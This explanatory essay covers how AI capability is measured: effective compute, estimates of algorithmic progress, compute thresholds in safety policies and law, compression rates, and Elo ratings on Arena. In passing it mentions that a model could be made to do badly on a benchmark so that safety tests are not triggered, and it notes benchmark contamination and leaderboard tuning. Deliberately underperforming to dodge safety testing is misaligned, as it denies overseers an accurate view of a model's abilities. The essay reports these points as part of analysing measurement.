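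*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking several things together, including how many researchers a company employs and how they spend their time. Readers can use those records to check claims about AI labor. If a lab says its agents do the work of 1,000 researchers on tasks its staff used to do, the time logs should show staff spending far fewer hours on those tasks.

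## Effective compute: measuring capability by the training it would have taken

Developers decide how much computation to use to train a model before anyone knows what it will be able to do. They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication. For a language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens it trains on. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so training it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

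Raw training computation has a true zero and adds up, and among models trained in the same way, more of it reliably brings better performance. But it doesn't capture the gains from better training methods. Epoch AI gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model from 2025 that used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but scores far higher on MMLU.

Rating models this way is like rating steam engines by the coal they burn. Watt based his royalties on a better comparison, with the coal that an older Newcomen engine would have needed for the same work. Effective compute applies this idea to AI. It is the training computation that a fixed older method would have needed to match a model's performance. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the new method cuts that computation, so

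$$\text{effective compute} = \text{compute-equivalent gain} \times \text{actual training computation}$$

### Finding the multiplier

Calculating the gain requires choosing an older method for comparison, a measure of performance and a scale. The description of the older method has to cover the network's design, the data, and how to divide computation between a larger model and more text. The usual measure of performance is cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability, on average, to the text that actually comes next. The next step is to train models of several sizes with the older method, plot their loss against computation, and use the curve to find how much computation the older method needs to match the new model's loss.

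Sometimes researchers can take a shortcut and estimate a gain from published results. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) did this for the Transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2017. On a test of translation from English to German, the smaller of the two original Transformers did slightly better than a combination of several older models. The combination had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and the Transformer 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23 times. On a test from English to French, the larger Transformer roughly matched a combination that had taken 52 times as much computation to train. The paper therefore puts the gain at 20 to 50 times.

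### When one multiplier is enough

Loss usually falls as a power of training computation, toward a floor that no model can get below. Let *C* be the computation that the old method uses and *C′* the computation that the new method needs to match it. If the loss above the floor is *aC*^(−α) for the old method and *a′C′*^(−α′) for the new one, they match when

$$aC^{-\alpha} = a'C'^{-\alpha'}$$

Solving for *C′* and dividing *C* by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

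$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a}{a'}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,1-\alpha/\alpha'}$$

If the exponents α and α′ are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the two methods' lines are parallel. If the new method has the larger exponent, its line is steeper and the gain grows with computation, so a figure such as "a factor of ten" is correct at only one scale.

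*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measured these exponents by training small models. It compared a modern Transformer with a "retro" one that lacks four later refinements, and with an LSTM, the standard design for text before 2017. In the 2026 revision, the exponents are 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. A single multiplier is therefore nearly enough to compare the two Transformers, but not to compare either with the LSTM.

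With the LSTM as the old method and the modern Transformer as the new one, the formula gives a gain that grows as *C*^0.28, so multiplying the LSTM's computation by 100 should multiply the gain by about 3.6. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the floor. Reaching a loss of 2.5 takes an LSTM about 100 times as much computation as reaching 3.4, and at that loss it needed 29 times as much as the Transformer.

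### Gains that don't multiply

Researchers often estimate the value of a refinement by ablation, which means removing it from a modern model and measuring how much more computation the model then needs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most refinements were worth less than a factor of two. For example, a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text was worth a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function was worth 1.17.

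Multiplying such gains together overstates the total. The individual estimates for the four refinements missing from the retro Transformer implied a combined gain of 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33. For the whole change from LSTM to modern Transformer, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. The old part's poor fit adds to the measured difference, so the new part looks more valuable than it is.

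### Exponential progress or none

When gains grow with scale, even the measured rate of progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of modern Transformers that share one design, each trained with more computation than the last. The design is a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network works on each token, and they assume it gives a constant twofold gain over an ordinary Transformer. The gain grows by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at two when measured against the ordinary Transformer, so by that second measure there is no progress. Because the design never changes, the growth comes entirely from using more computation.

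The constant factor of two may be wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains from mixtures of experts, 7 times at 10²² FLOP and 20 times at 10²⁰, and in both the gain increased with scale. If the gain does increase with scale, progress measured against the ordinary Transformer would not be zero, but it would still differ from progress measured against the LSTM, and neither rate is more correct.

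### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted a formula to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, in which loss depends on model size, amount of data and publication date. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolated this kind of trend to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2014 and 2023, although later papers often date the figure from 2012. Physical computation grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion times.

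Ho and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. Small errors in the halving time also compound. Over nine years, the two ends of their interval for the halving time correspond to total gains of about 190-fold and 17-million-fold.

Whitfill (2025) raised a different problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The formula assumes that all models from the same date are equally well designed, but some laboratories have better methods than others and choose their data and computation accordingly. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the formula attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. It overestimates progress if better methods lead those laboratories to use less data.

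Whitfill suspects the second. In controlled experiments, loss falls as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives 0.04. They attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. They divide by this exponent to calculate the rate of progress, so Whitfill estimates, as a first pass, that they overstate the rate by about a factor of nine.

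The correction applies to the growth rate, so it would cut the 22,000 to about 3, not 2,400. A gain of only 3 is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a gain of 7.9 on tiny models, which benefit least from the Transformer. Whitfill's objection is a good reason to distrust the old estimate, but we can't derive a reliable new one from it.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total from its parts. At small scale, they could account for a gain of less than 100, even with generous allowances for better data and tokenizers. They then extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

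| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 |
| A better division of computation between model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total of 3,360. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the total depends on a very large extrapolation. If the difference between the LSTM's exponent and the Transformer's is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves still agree with the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The abstract of the paper's conference version, by Gundlach and colleagues, gives 6,930 instead of 3,360. The paper is more convincing on why the gains depend on scale than on the size of the total.

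Other estimates cover later years or more of the training process. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is much higher, though Epoch warns that this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Performance measure | Gain per year |
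|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.1 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2019–2026 | GPT-2's loss | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Loss | 2.7 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Capabilities in general | 10 (80% interval 2 to 50) |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which measures performance with an index fitted to many benchmarks, also found a very wide range. It had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

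### Choosing what to match

The chosen level of performance can matter as much as the choice of measure. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated how fast the computation needed to recognize images was falling. At 60% accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months. At 80% it halved every 6.7 months, and at 88%, close to the best result at the time, every 0.67 months. Someone who wants to report fast progress can therefore get a rate more than ten times higher by choosing 88% accuracy instead of 60%.

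A gain in effective compute can disappear when capability is measured differently. Reasoning training rewards a model for working through a problem to a correct answer, which doesn't necessarily make it better at predicting ordinary text. Tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code don't change the loss at all, so by that measure they add nothing. Using scores on difficult science and mathematics questions, Epoch AI estimates the gain from early reasoning models at a factor of about 10. It also cites estimates of 5 to 30 for individual techniques that developers apply after the main training run. Effective compute doesn't count the much larger amount of computation that reasoning models use each time they answer.

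Progress can also be uneven across skills. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI improves quickly at optimizing algorithms but slowly at the skills that matter to the wider economy. How fast effective compute grows would then depend on which tasks the old method had to match.

If the old method's performance levels off below the new model's, no amount of computation would let the old method match the new model. The new model's effective compute is then infinite or undefined, however small the practical difference between the two.

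Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one, and its measured gain depends on whether the larger model's training counts. DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training computation. The gain is more than 30-fold if BERT's training is left out, and it disappears if BERT's training is included. Distillation still saves computation for a company that already has the large model. However, it does not help a laboratory get beyond its own best model, and people who ask about effective compute usually want to know whether a method does that.

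### Years of AI progress

Some forecasts and policies express a gain as "years of AI progress", meaning the time that AI would have needed for the same gain at its usual pace. When effective compute is the underlying measure, the conversion is

$$\text{years of progress} = \frac{\ln(\text{growth in effective compute})}{\ln(\text{usual growth per year})}$$

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain what doubling the speed of progress would mean. In its example, physical computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Two years of progress in one year would therefore be 81-fold growth, rather than 18-fold. If physical computation still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient within the year. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress, so algorithmic progress has to triple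 in speed for overall progress to double.

The conversion is only as accurate as the estimate of growth in a normal year. Epoch AI's best guess is that software progress multiplies effective compute by 10 each year. With the same yearly tripling of computation, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, so 81-fold growth represents 1.3 years of progress rather than two.

One can also skip effective compute and define a year of progress by how much frontier models gained in a typical year on some other measure. The figure of eight months of progress from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was calculated this way from time horizons. This avoids retraining old methods, but the answer still depends on the measure and on which years count as typical. Anthropic (2026) had to clarify its wording after version 3.0 of its policy referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. That could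 mean either twice the progress in capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic meant the first. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, instead compares the pace with the expected rate and with the fastest rate achieved without much help from AI over at least three generations of models.

### Triggers in safety policies and law

AI companies once used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, quotes two early policies in an Alignment Forum post. OpenAI planned to run its evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or after a major algorithmic breakthrough, but did not define the term. Anthropic defined it as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in training techniques, and planned to track it through measures such as loss. Neither company specified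 which older techniques to use as the baseline or at what scale to compare them.

Anthropic also found such triggers hard to apply. Its first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin to keep further training between tests from carrying a model past a danger threshold. In October 2024, the company admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. Version 3.4 of the policy no longer ties testing to effective compute. It requires a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those already analyzed. The calculation with 9 and 81 remains only as an illustration in a footnote.

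Lawmakers have used raw computation rather than effective compute. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, from 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer can use its own records to check whether a model exceeds either threshold, without choosing a benchmark or an older training method for comparison.

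The drawback of a fixed compute threshold is that models of a given capability can fall below it as training methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train in 2024 would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in 2027. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a model of the same capability would take 10²² FLOP. To account for this, the AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold as algorithms improve.

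The threshold may lose its meaning more slowly than these rates suggest. Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results, in which efficiency grew 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 for developers whose budgets kept growing, but only 155-fold for anyone who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A strict limit on the size of training runs would hold back gains that appear only at larger scales, so Forethought thinks such a limit needs an additional ban on algorithmic research less than its supporters assume. But the 155-fold figure is for one very small budget. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, developers could still use every algorithmic improvement that works at that scale, and nobody knows how many remain to be found.

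### Should anyone use it?

Larsen argues that people should mostly stop using effective compute, because it depends on the benchmark and on the scale, and its users rarely state either. It also adapts badly to new kinds of systems, such as one that reasons better than its predecessor but knows fewer facts. Larsen would rather tie safety tests directly to benchmark scores, for example by running the full set of tests after every 5% improvement on a simple benchmark. Companies could cheat by making a model do badly on the benchmark, but Larsen notes that they could cheat the same way with effective compute, since it is also calculated from a benchmark.

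This argument is right about safety triggers. Effective compute cannot contain more information about a model than the score it comes from, and converting the score into FLOP adds the errors in the old method's curve. But Larsen's alternative brings back the floor and ceiling of benchmark scores, so a company would have to replace the benchmark every year or two and decide each time how the new steps compare with the old.

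Raw computation is not a satisfactory replacement either. Larsen told a reader who suggested it that two models with the same training computation can differ greatly in ability if only one of them uses a large algorithmic improvement.

Effective compute is most useful for comparing better algorithms with more hardware. A laboratory that can either buy three times as many chips or adopt a method that triples its effective compute can compare the costs, provided it measured the method's gain near the scale at which it will train. Forecasters need the same unit to combine growth in chips with progress in algorithms, which is why Cunningham and colleagues build their model of AI progress around algorithmic efficiency. They acknowledge that a fuller account would include abilities other than predicting text and the way efficiency gains depend on scale.

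Effective compute, like the time horizon, needs a logarithmic scale to measure ability. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues found for modern Transformers, each tenfold increase in computation lowers the remaining loss above the floor by 19%. A model with ten times the effective compute is therefore one such step better, not ten times as capable. Effective compute also doesn't specify what a model will be able to do. Larsen notes that a dangerous ability could appear within a fourfold increase, even if smaller models showed no sign of it.

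## Prediction loss and compression rate

Effective compute takes a model's cross-entropy loss and converts it into training computation. But the loss already has a unit of its own, the bit, which has the best claim of any candidate to be natural. If a model gave probability *p* to the piece of text that came next, the surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, and the cross-entropy loss is the average surprise over a text. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin toss. Bits add up, as noted earlier, because the probabilities of independent events multiply, and their absolute zero here is perfect prediction. Nobody has to time an engineer, assemble a pool of opponents or retrain an older model to fix the size of a bit. (Many papers use nats, which replace log₂ with the natural logarithm. One nat is always 1.44 bits.)

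### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon used people to measure how predictable English is. A subject guessed the first character of an unfamiliar passage, learned the right answer, and went on to the next character. In one passage of 129 characters, 89 guesses were right. The errors came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables.

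Shannon then replaced every correctly guessed character with a dash. This loses no information, because an identical twin who makes the same guesses could restore the passage by replacing each dash with their guess. A text that someone can predict well therefore fits into less space.

For a finer measurement, the subject kept guessing until the answer was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. With the previous 100 letters known, the first guess was right 80% of the time. Let *qᵢ* be the share of characters that took *i* guesses. The entropy *H* is the average number of bits per character that an ideal predictor would need with the same context, and it lies between two limits:

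$$\sum_i i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The upper limit is the number of bits per character needed to store the guess counts, which is low because most of the counts are 1. With 100 letters of context, the lower and upper limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with about 4.75 bits if the 26 letters and the space were equally likely. The samples came from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon noted that newspapers, scientific writing and poetry were generally harder to guess.

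### From predictions to a compressed file

A language model can take the place of both twins, and it gives a probability for every possible next token rather than a single guess. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to encode the text as a file. Suppose there are only three tokens, A, B and C, to which the model gives probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 into slices of those sizes, so A gets the slice from 0 to 0.5. If the text begins with A, the encoder keeps that slice and divides it again, using the model's probabilities for the second token. If these are the same as before and the second token is B, the remaining slice runs from 0.25 to 0.375.

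That slice has a width of 1/8, and the three binary digits 010 are enough to identify it. The decoder runs the same model, determines that the number lies in A's slice, divides that slice in the same way and finds B. Each token multiplies the width by its probability *p*, so it adds −log₂ *p* bits to the file. A token with a probability of 50% adds one bit, and a token with a probability of 1% adds 6.6. Rounding adds less than two bits to the whole file. The compression therefore depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes.

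Developers usually report the loss per token, which is misleading when models divide text differently. A longer token covers more text and is harder to predict. Bits per byte corrects for this:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{loss in nats per token}}{\ln 2 \times \text{bytes per token}}$$

Here are two models with different tokenizers:

| | Nats per token | Bytes per token | Bits per token | Bits per byte |
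|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.89 | 0.64 |
| Model B | 1.7 | 3.5 | 2.45 | 0.70 |

Model B has the lower loss per token but compresses worse. It would shrink a megabyte of text to about 88 kilobytes, compared with 80 for model A. Some papers use bits per character instead of bits per byte. The two are nearly the same for English, where most characters take one byte.

Comparing two such figures also requires checking how much earlier text each model could see, because more context makes the next token easier to predict. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore gave every model the same 1,900-token window in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*.

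### How well language models compress

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested the idea on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. Their largest model was Chinchilla 70B, which Google DeepMind had trained mainly on text. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original:

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech |
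|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 (used by 7-Zip) | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. On Wikipedia, Chinchilla achieved about 0.66 bits per byte, compared with 2.58 for gzip. It also compressed images and sound better than PNG and FLAC, which were designed for them, although its developers had not trained it on either. It apparently picked up the patterns from the data it had just seen.

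These percentages leave out the model, which the decoder also needs. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so with the model included, the compressed version is 140 times the size of the original text. Huang and colleagues argue that the model's size becomes negligible over a large enough volume of text. A model that had memorized the test text would compress it to almost nothing. To prevent this kind of cheating, they used text from the few months before their study.

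### Does better compression mean more ability?

Huang and colleagues measured how well 31 public models compressed web pages, code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. They compared the results, in bits per character, with the models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Within each field, the correlation between bits per character and the average score was about −0.95. A straight line fitted to the overall averages had an error of about 3 percentage points, hardly more than rewording the questions can cause. Compression can also help to expose inflated scores: three Qwen models from Alibaba scored higher in mathematics than their compression predicted, and Huang and colleagues found signs that their training data had included benchmark questions.

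A straight line can't hold over the whole range, because scores stop at 100% and bits per character can keep falling. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear linear relation. With a broader set of tasks and programming languages, the logarithm of the score rose roughly linearly as bits per character fell. The typical error was 0.057, compared with 0.115 for a line through the plain scores, although an error in a logarithm may not be comparable with an error in a score. On such a curve, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor, so a reduction that raises one model from 20% to 25% would raise another from 40% to 50%.

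Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line may have been a short piece of this curve. In both studies, though, the shape depends on which benchmarks the researchers chose and how hard those benchmarks were. The correlations are good evidence that ranking models by bits puts them in the right order, but they don't show that each bit saved adds the same amount of ability.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them at many points during training. Models with the same loss did about equally well on 12 sets of tasks, whatever their size. At a loss of around 2.0, for example, all three sizes had similar scores on trivia questions. The relationship between loss and scores was much the same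 for a further 28 small models trained on different amounts of text.

Some curves had a long flat stretch. On MMLU, whose questions have four options, accuracy stayed near 25% until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats per token. Performance on school mathematics problems and a Chinese examination set began to rise at about the same loss. The probability that the models gave to the correct answer also began to rise only then, so the flat stretch was not just an effect of marking answers right or wrong. A reduction of 0.1 nats therefore had a visible effect on these tasks only below the threshold. The figure of 2.2 applies only to that tokenizer and mixture of text, so nobody can use it to predict when a different model will learn arithmetic.

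### Which text?

Although a bit is a fixed unit, a compression score depends on which text is compressed. Huang and colleagues found that mathematics scores correlated much less strongly with compression of ordinary web pages than with compression of mathematical text. For MMLU, the correlation strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they used textbooks instead of web pages. In an extreme case, a small Transformer that Delétang and colleagues trained only on Wikipedia compressed Wikipedia text to 17% of its size but made images more than twice as large.

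Losses on different texts are at least related. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) compared models trained on six datasets, some of them all code and others all English, and found that the losses followed a shifted power law:

$$L_y - E_y = K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa}$$

*L* is the loss on text *x* or *y*, *E* is the estimated floor for that text, and *K* and *κ* are constants fitted to the data. If *κ* is 1.2, halving the loss above the floor on one text divides the loss above the floor on the other by 2.3. The paper warns that the relation may not hold for other pairs of datasets. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) found the same form of relation across model designs, tokenizers and training settings, and concluded that the training data determine which curve a model follows.

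A developer who keeps the training data fixed and trains larger models can use the loss on one text to predict the loss on another. This is less useful for comparing two companies' models, because each company chooses its own training data. If one model is better on code and the other on novels, their scores in bits per byte depend on how much of each the test contains.

### A zero that no model can reach

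The loss falls toward a floor that is above zero unless the text is completely predictable from its context. How much the loss can still improve depends on this floor. A model that improves from 0.70 to 0.65 bits per byte has closed half the remaining gap if the floor is 0.60, but only an eighth if the floor is 0.30.

The lowest achievable loss is unknown. A model's loss gives only an upper limit on the entropy of the text, because a better model might predict it with fewer bits. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports 2.56 nats per token. At the paper's three to four characters per token, this is 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, close to Shannon's estimate from people's guesses of the next letter.

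The limit falls further when models see more of the text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured how many bits are needed to encode the next character, given up to about 10,000 characters of context. At 100 characters, the results were within Shannon's limits. On web pages, the number of bits kept falling slowly with more context, with no sign of leveling off, and it may approach zero in very long texts. Poems needed more bits, and the number seemed to level off, but the researchers can't tell whether poetry is inherently less predictable or the models had seen too little of it.

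### Bits of unequal value

Cross-entropy loss gives every bit the same weight, no matter how much depends on it. At model A's rate of compression, an article of 1,000 tokens takes about 2,900 bits. Suppose one token is the answer to a hard question, and a better model raises its probability from 10% to 90%. This saves 3.2 bits, or 0.1% of the total. If the model instead learns that the writer prefers "large" to "big", and so raises the probability of the right word from 50% to 90%, it saves 0.85 bits each time the word appears. Four uses of the word therefore save more bits than the answer does.

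Du and colleagues make the same distinction formally. Success on a question depends on the loss on its answer, but the training loss is an average over every token in every document. The two losses often fall together, but not always, as the flat stretches in the paper's results show.

An ability can also be valuable even if it saves few bits. Scheibner and colleagues followed one model through training and found that it learned to use the nearest characters quickly and distant ones much more slowly. Learning to use distant characters saved few bits, but a model needs that ability to check a contract against a definition ten pages earlier.

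### What post-training does to the measure

After the main training run, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Huang and colleagues left out such models because this training teaches them to answer requests instead of predicting arbitrary text, and a good answer may look quite unlike the average web page. In 2024, Huang and colleagues cited a common belief that later training leaves a model's intelligence largely unchanged. The large gains from reasoning training have since made that belief hard to maintain.

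Even a little extra training can change a benchmark score substantially. Xuyang and colleagues trained code models on about 5,000 examples to format their answers properly, and StarCoder2-3B's empty answers on one benchmark fell from 136 to 1. Compression may have been a better measure of ability than the benchmark score here, since some weak models moved closer to the fitted curve once their formatting errors were gone. The extra training probably revealed an ability the models already had, though reasoning training seems to do more than that.

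Ranking current models by compression rate can be misleading. Scheibner and colleagues found that Qwen3 8B compressed web pages about as well as two models with roughly an eighth of its parameters, although it scores far higher on standard benchmarks. It was also overconfident, since its own probabilities implied a lower loss than it actually had on the text. The study doesn't establish whether later training or the choice of training data is responsible.

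Bits per byte works best for comparing models before post-training, on text that no model has trained on. It doesn't require much text. Huang and colleagues found that its correlation with benchmark scores stopped improving at around 3 million characters. *Information Capacity* (2025) relates compression to the computation a model needs, because larger models compress better but take more computation to run. Outsiders usually can't make these comparisons for the strongest models, because the calculation requires the probability of every token and companies often don't provide it.

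### People against models

On this scale, even weak models beat people. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from the web. The people were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 56%. GPT-Neo-125M, a model with about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

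The comparison is somewhat unfair to people, who don't normally divide words into tokens. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words. Accuracy also ignores how confident a guess is, so they ran a second experiment to estimate people's loss. Since nobody can give probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 participants saw two candidates at a time and judged how likely each was to be the real next token. People did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2. Part of the difference probably arose because participants could choose only from 11 probabilities between 1% and 99%, and some found the scoring hard to understand.

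Much of models' advantage over people in predicting text comes from memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) gives the example of a sentence about the city where Elvis Presley was born. A reader who doesn't know that it was Tupelo can't predict the word, however well they understand the sentence. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by the age of 12, while developers train models on as many as 15 trillion. Models can also repeat a passage from many pages earlier almost word for word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better were also better at predicting where readers slow down. Among newer models, those that predict text better are worse at this, because they assign high probabilities to many words that surprise people.

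Predicting text is also a different skill from writing it. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to assign the right probabilities to all the continuations someone else might have written. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can beat people at prediction and still plan badly. GPT-2, for example, had a time horizon of two seconds. If "human level" were marked on the bits-per-byte scale, a model that could do almost no useful work would therefore count as superhuman.

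## Elo points and capability indexes

An Elo rating measures a model by its results against other models. Someone has to decide which model won each matchup, but nobody has to choose a text, as with cross-entropy loss, time an engineer or write down the right answer. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating for chess players, and people now use similar ratings for chatbots, coding tools and image generators.

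### From strengths to points

Elo ratings follow from a model of paired contests that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each player a positive number, the strength *s*, and assumes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

The odds that A wins are therefore *s*_A divided by *s*_B. A player of strength 6 beats a player of strength 2 three times for every loss. An Elo rating *R* is the logarithm of strength, stretched and shifted:

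$$R = 400 \log_{10} s + \text{constant}$$

Subtracting one rating from another removes the constant:

$$\text{odds that A wins} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}$$

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

This is the logistic success model with an opponent in place of the task, and one unit of log-odds equals about 174 points.

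The strengths form a ratio scale. A player of strength zero would lose to everyone, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against any opponent. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that Elo points have neither property. A grandmaster rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as a club player rated 1,400. Under the model, the grandmaster's odds of beating the club player are about 3,000 to 1, but that ratio compares only their chances of winning.

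Being good at a competitive game is nearly the same as winning it, but in other activities a small difference in ability can produce a very high win rate. A runner who is reliably 1% faster than a rival wins almost every race, so a rating based only on race results would put the two hundreds of points apart. Lewis similarly argues that an AI model that gets the better score in 999 of 1,000 coding contests has odds of winning of about 1,000 to 1, but need not be 1,000 times better at coding.

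### What a point depends on

Luck shrinks the rating gaps between players. The stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football, so the same advantage in skill can be worth more Elo points in tennis. Careless judges have the same effect as luck. Suppose attentive voters would prefer one chatbot to another 91% of the time, a gap of 400 points. If half the voters choose at random, the first chatbot wins only 70% of the votes, and the gap falls to about 150 points.

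The mix of tasks can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A beats model B in 80% of coding contests and 40% of writing contests. With equal numbers of each, A wins 60% overall and leads by 70 points. If 80% of the contests are coding, A leads by 164 points, and if 80% are writing, it trails by 14.

Draws matter most among chess engines. The best ones make so few clear mistakes that a slightly weaker engine can repeatedly draw against them from the normal starting position, so tournament organizers use starting positions that favor one side. Suppose the better of two engines wins 10% of normal games and draws the rest. Counting a draw as half a win, it scores 55%, which is a lead of 35 Elo points. From unbalanced positions it might win 40%, draw 50% and lose 10%, for a score of 65% and a lead of 108 points, about three times the gap between the same two engines in normal games. Lewis is unsure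 whether such tournaments reveal another part of chess ability or are no longer really chess.

A different problem arises when an engine wins every game against people. Those results imply an infinite rating advantage, however many games they play. Few people would call the engine infinitely better at chess, especially since it wins largely because people make clear mistakes and it doesn't.

The choice of opponents matters mainly because results don't always follow the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, odds multiply, so if A has odds of 3 to 1 against B, and B has 2 to 1 against C, then A should have 6 to 1 against C, even if they have never met. Suppose instead that voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60% to 40%. If each pair meets equally often, the model gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts 50% for every contest. If A and C are never matched, it rates A 141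 points above C, although C would win 60% of contests between them.

### Arena and its critics

The best-known ratings of this kind for AI come from Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to its website type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. Arena then fits Bradley-Terry strengths to the votes.

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena's leaderboard that differed from the public release. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." The episode showed that a company can tune a model to the preferences of the people who judge it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, also from 2025, warns that models may also overfit to the formats and subjects popular on the leaderboard.

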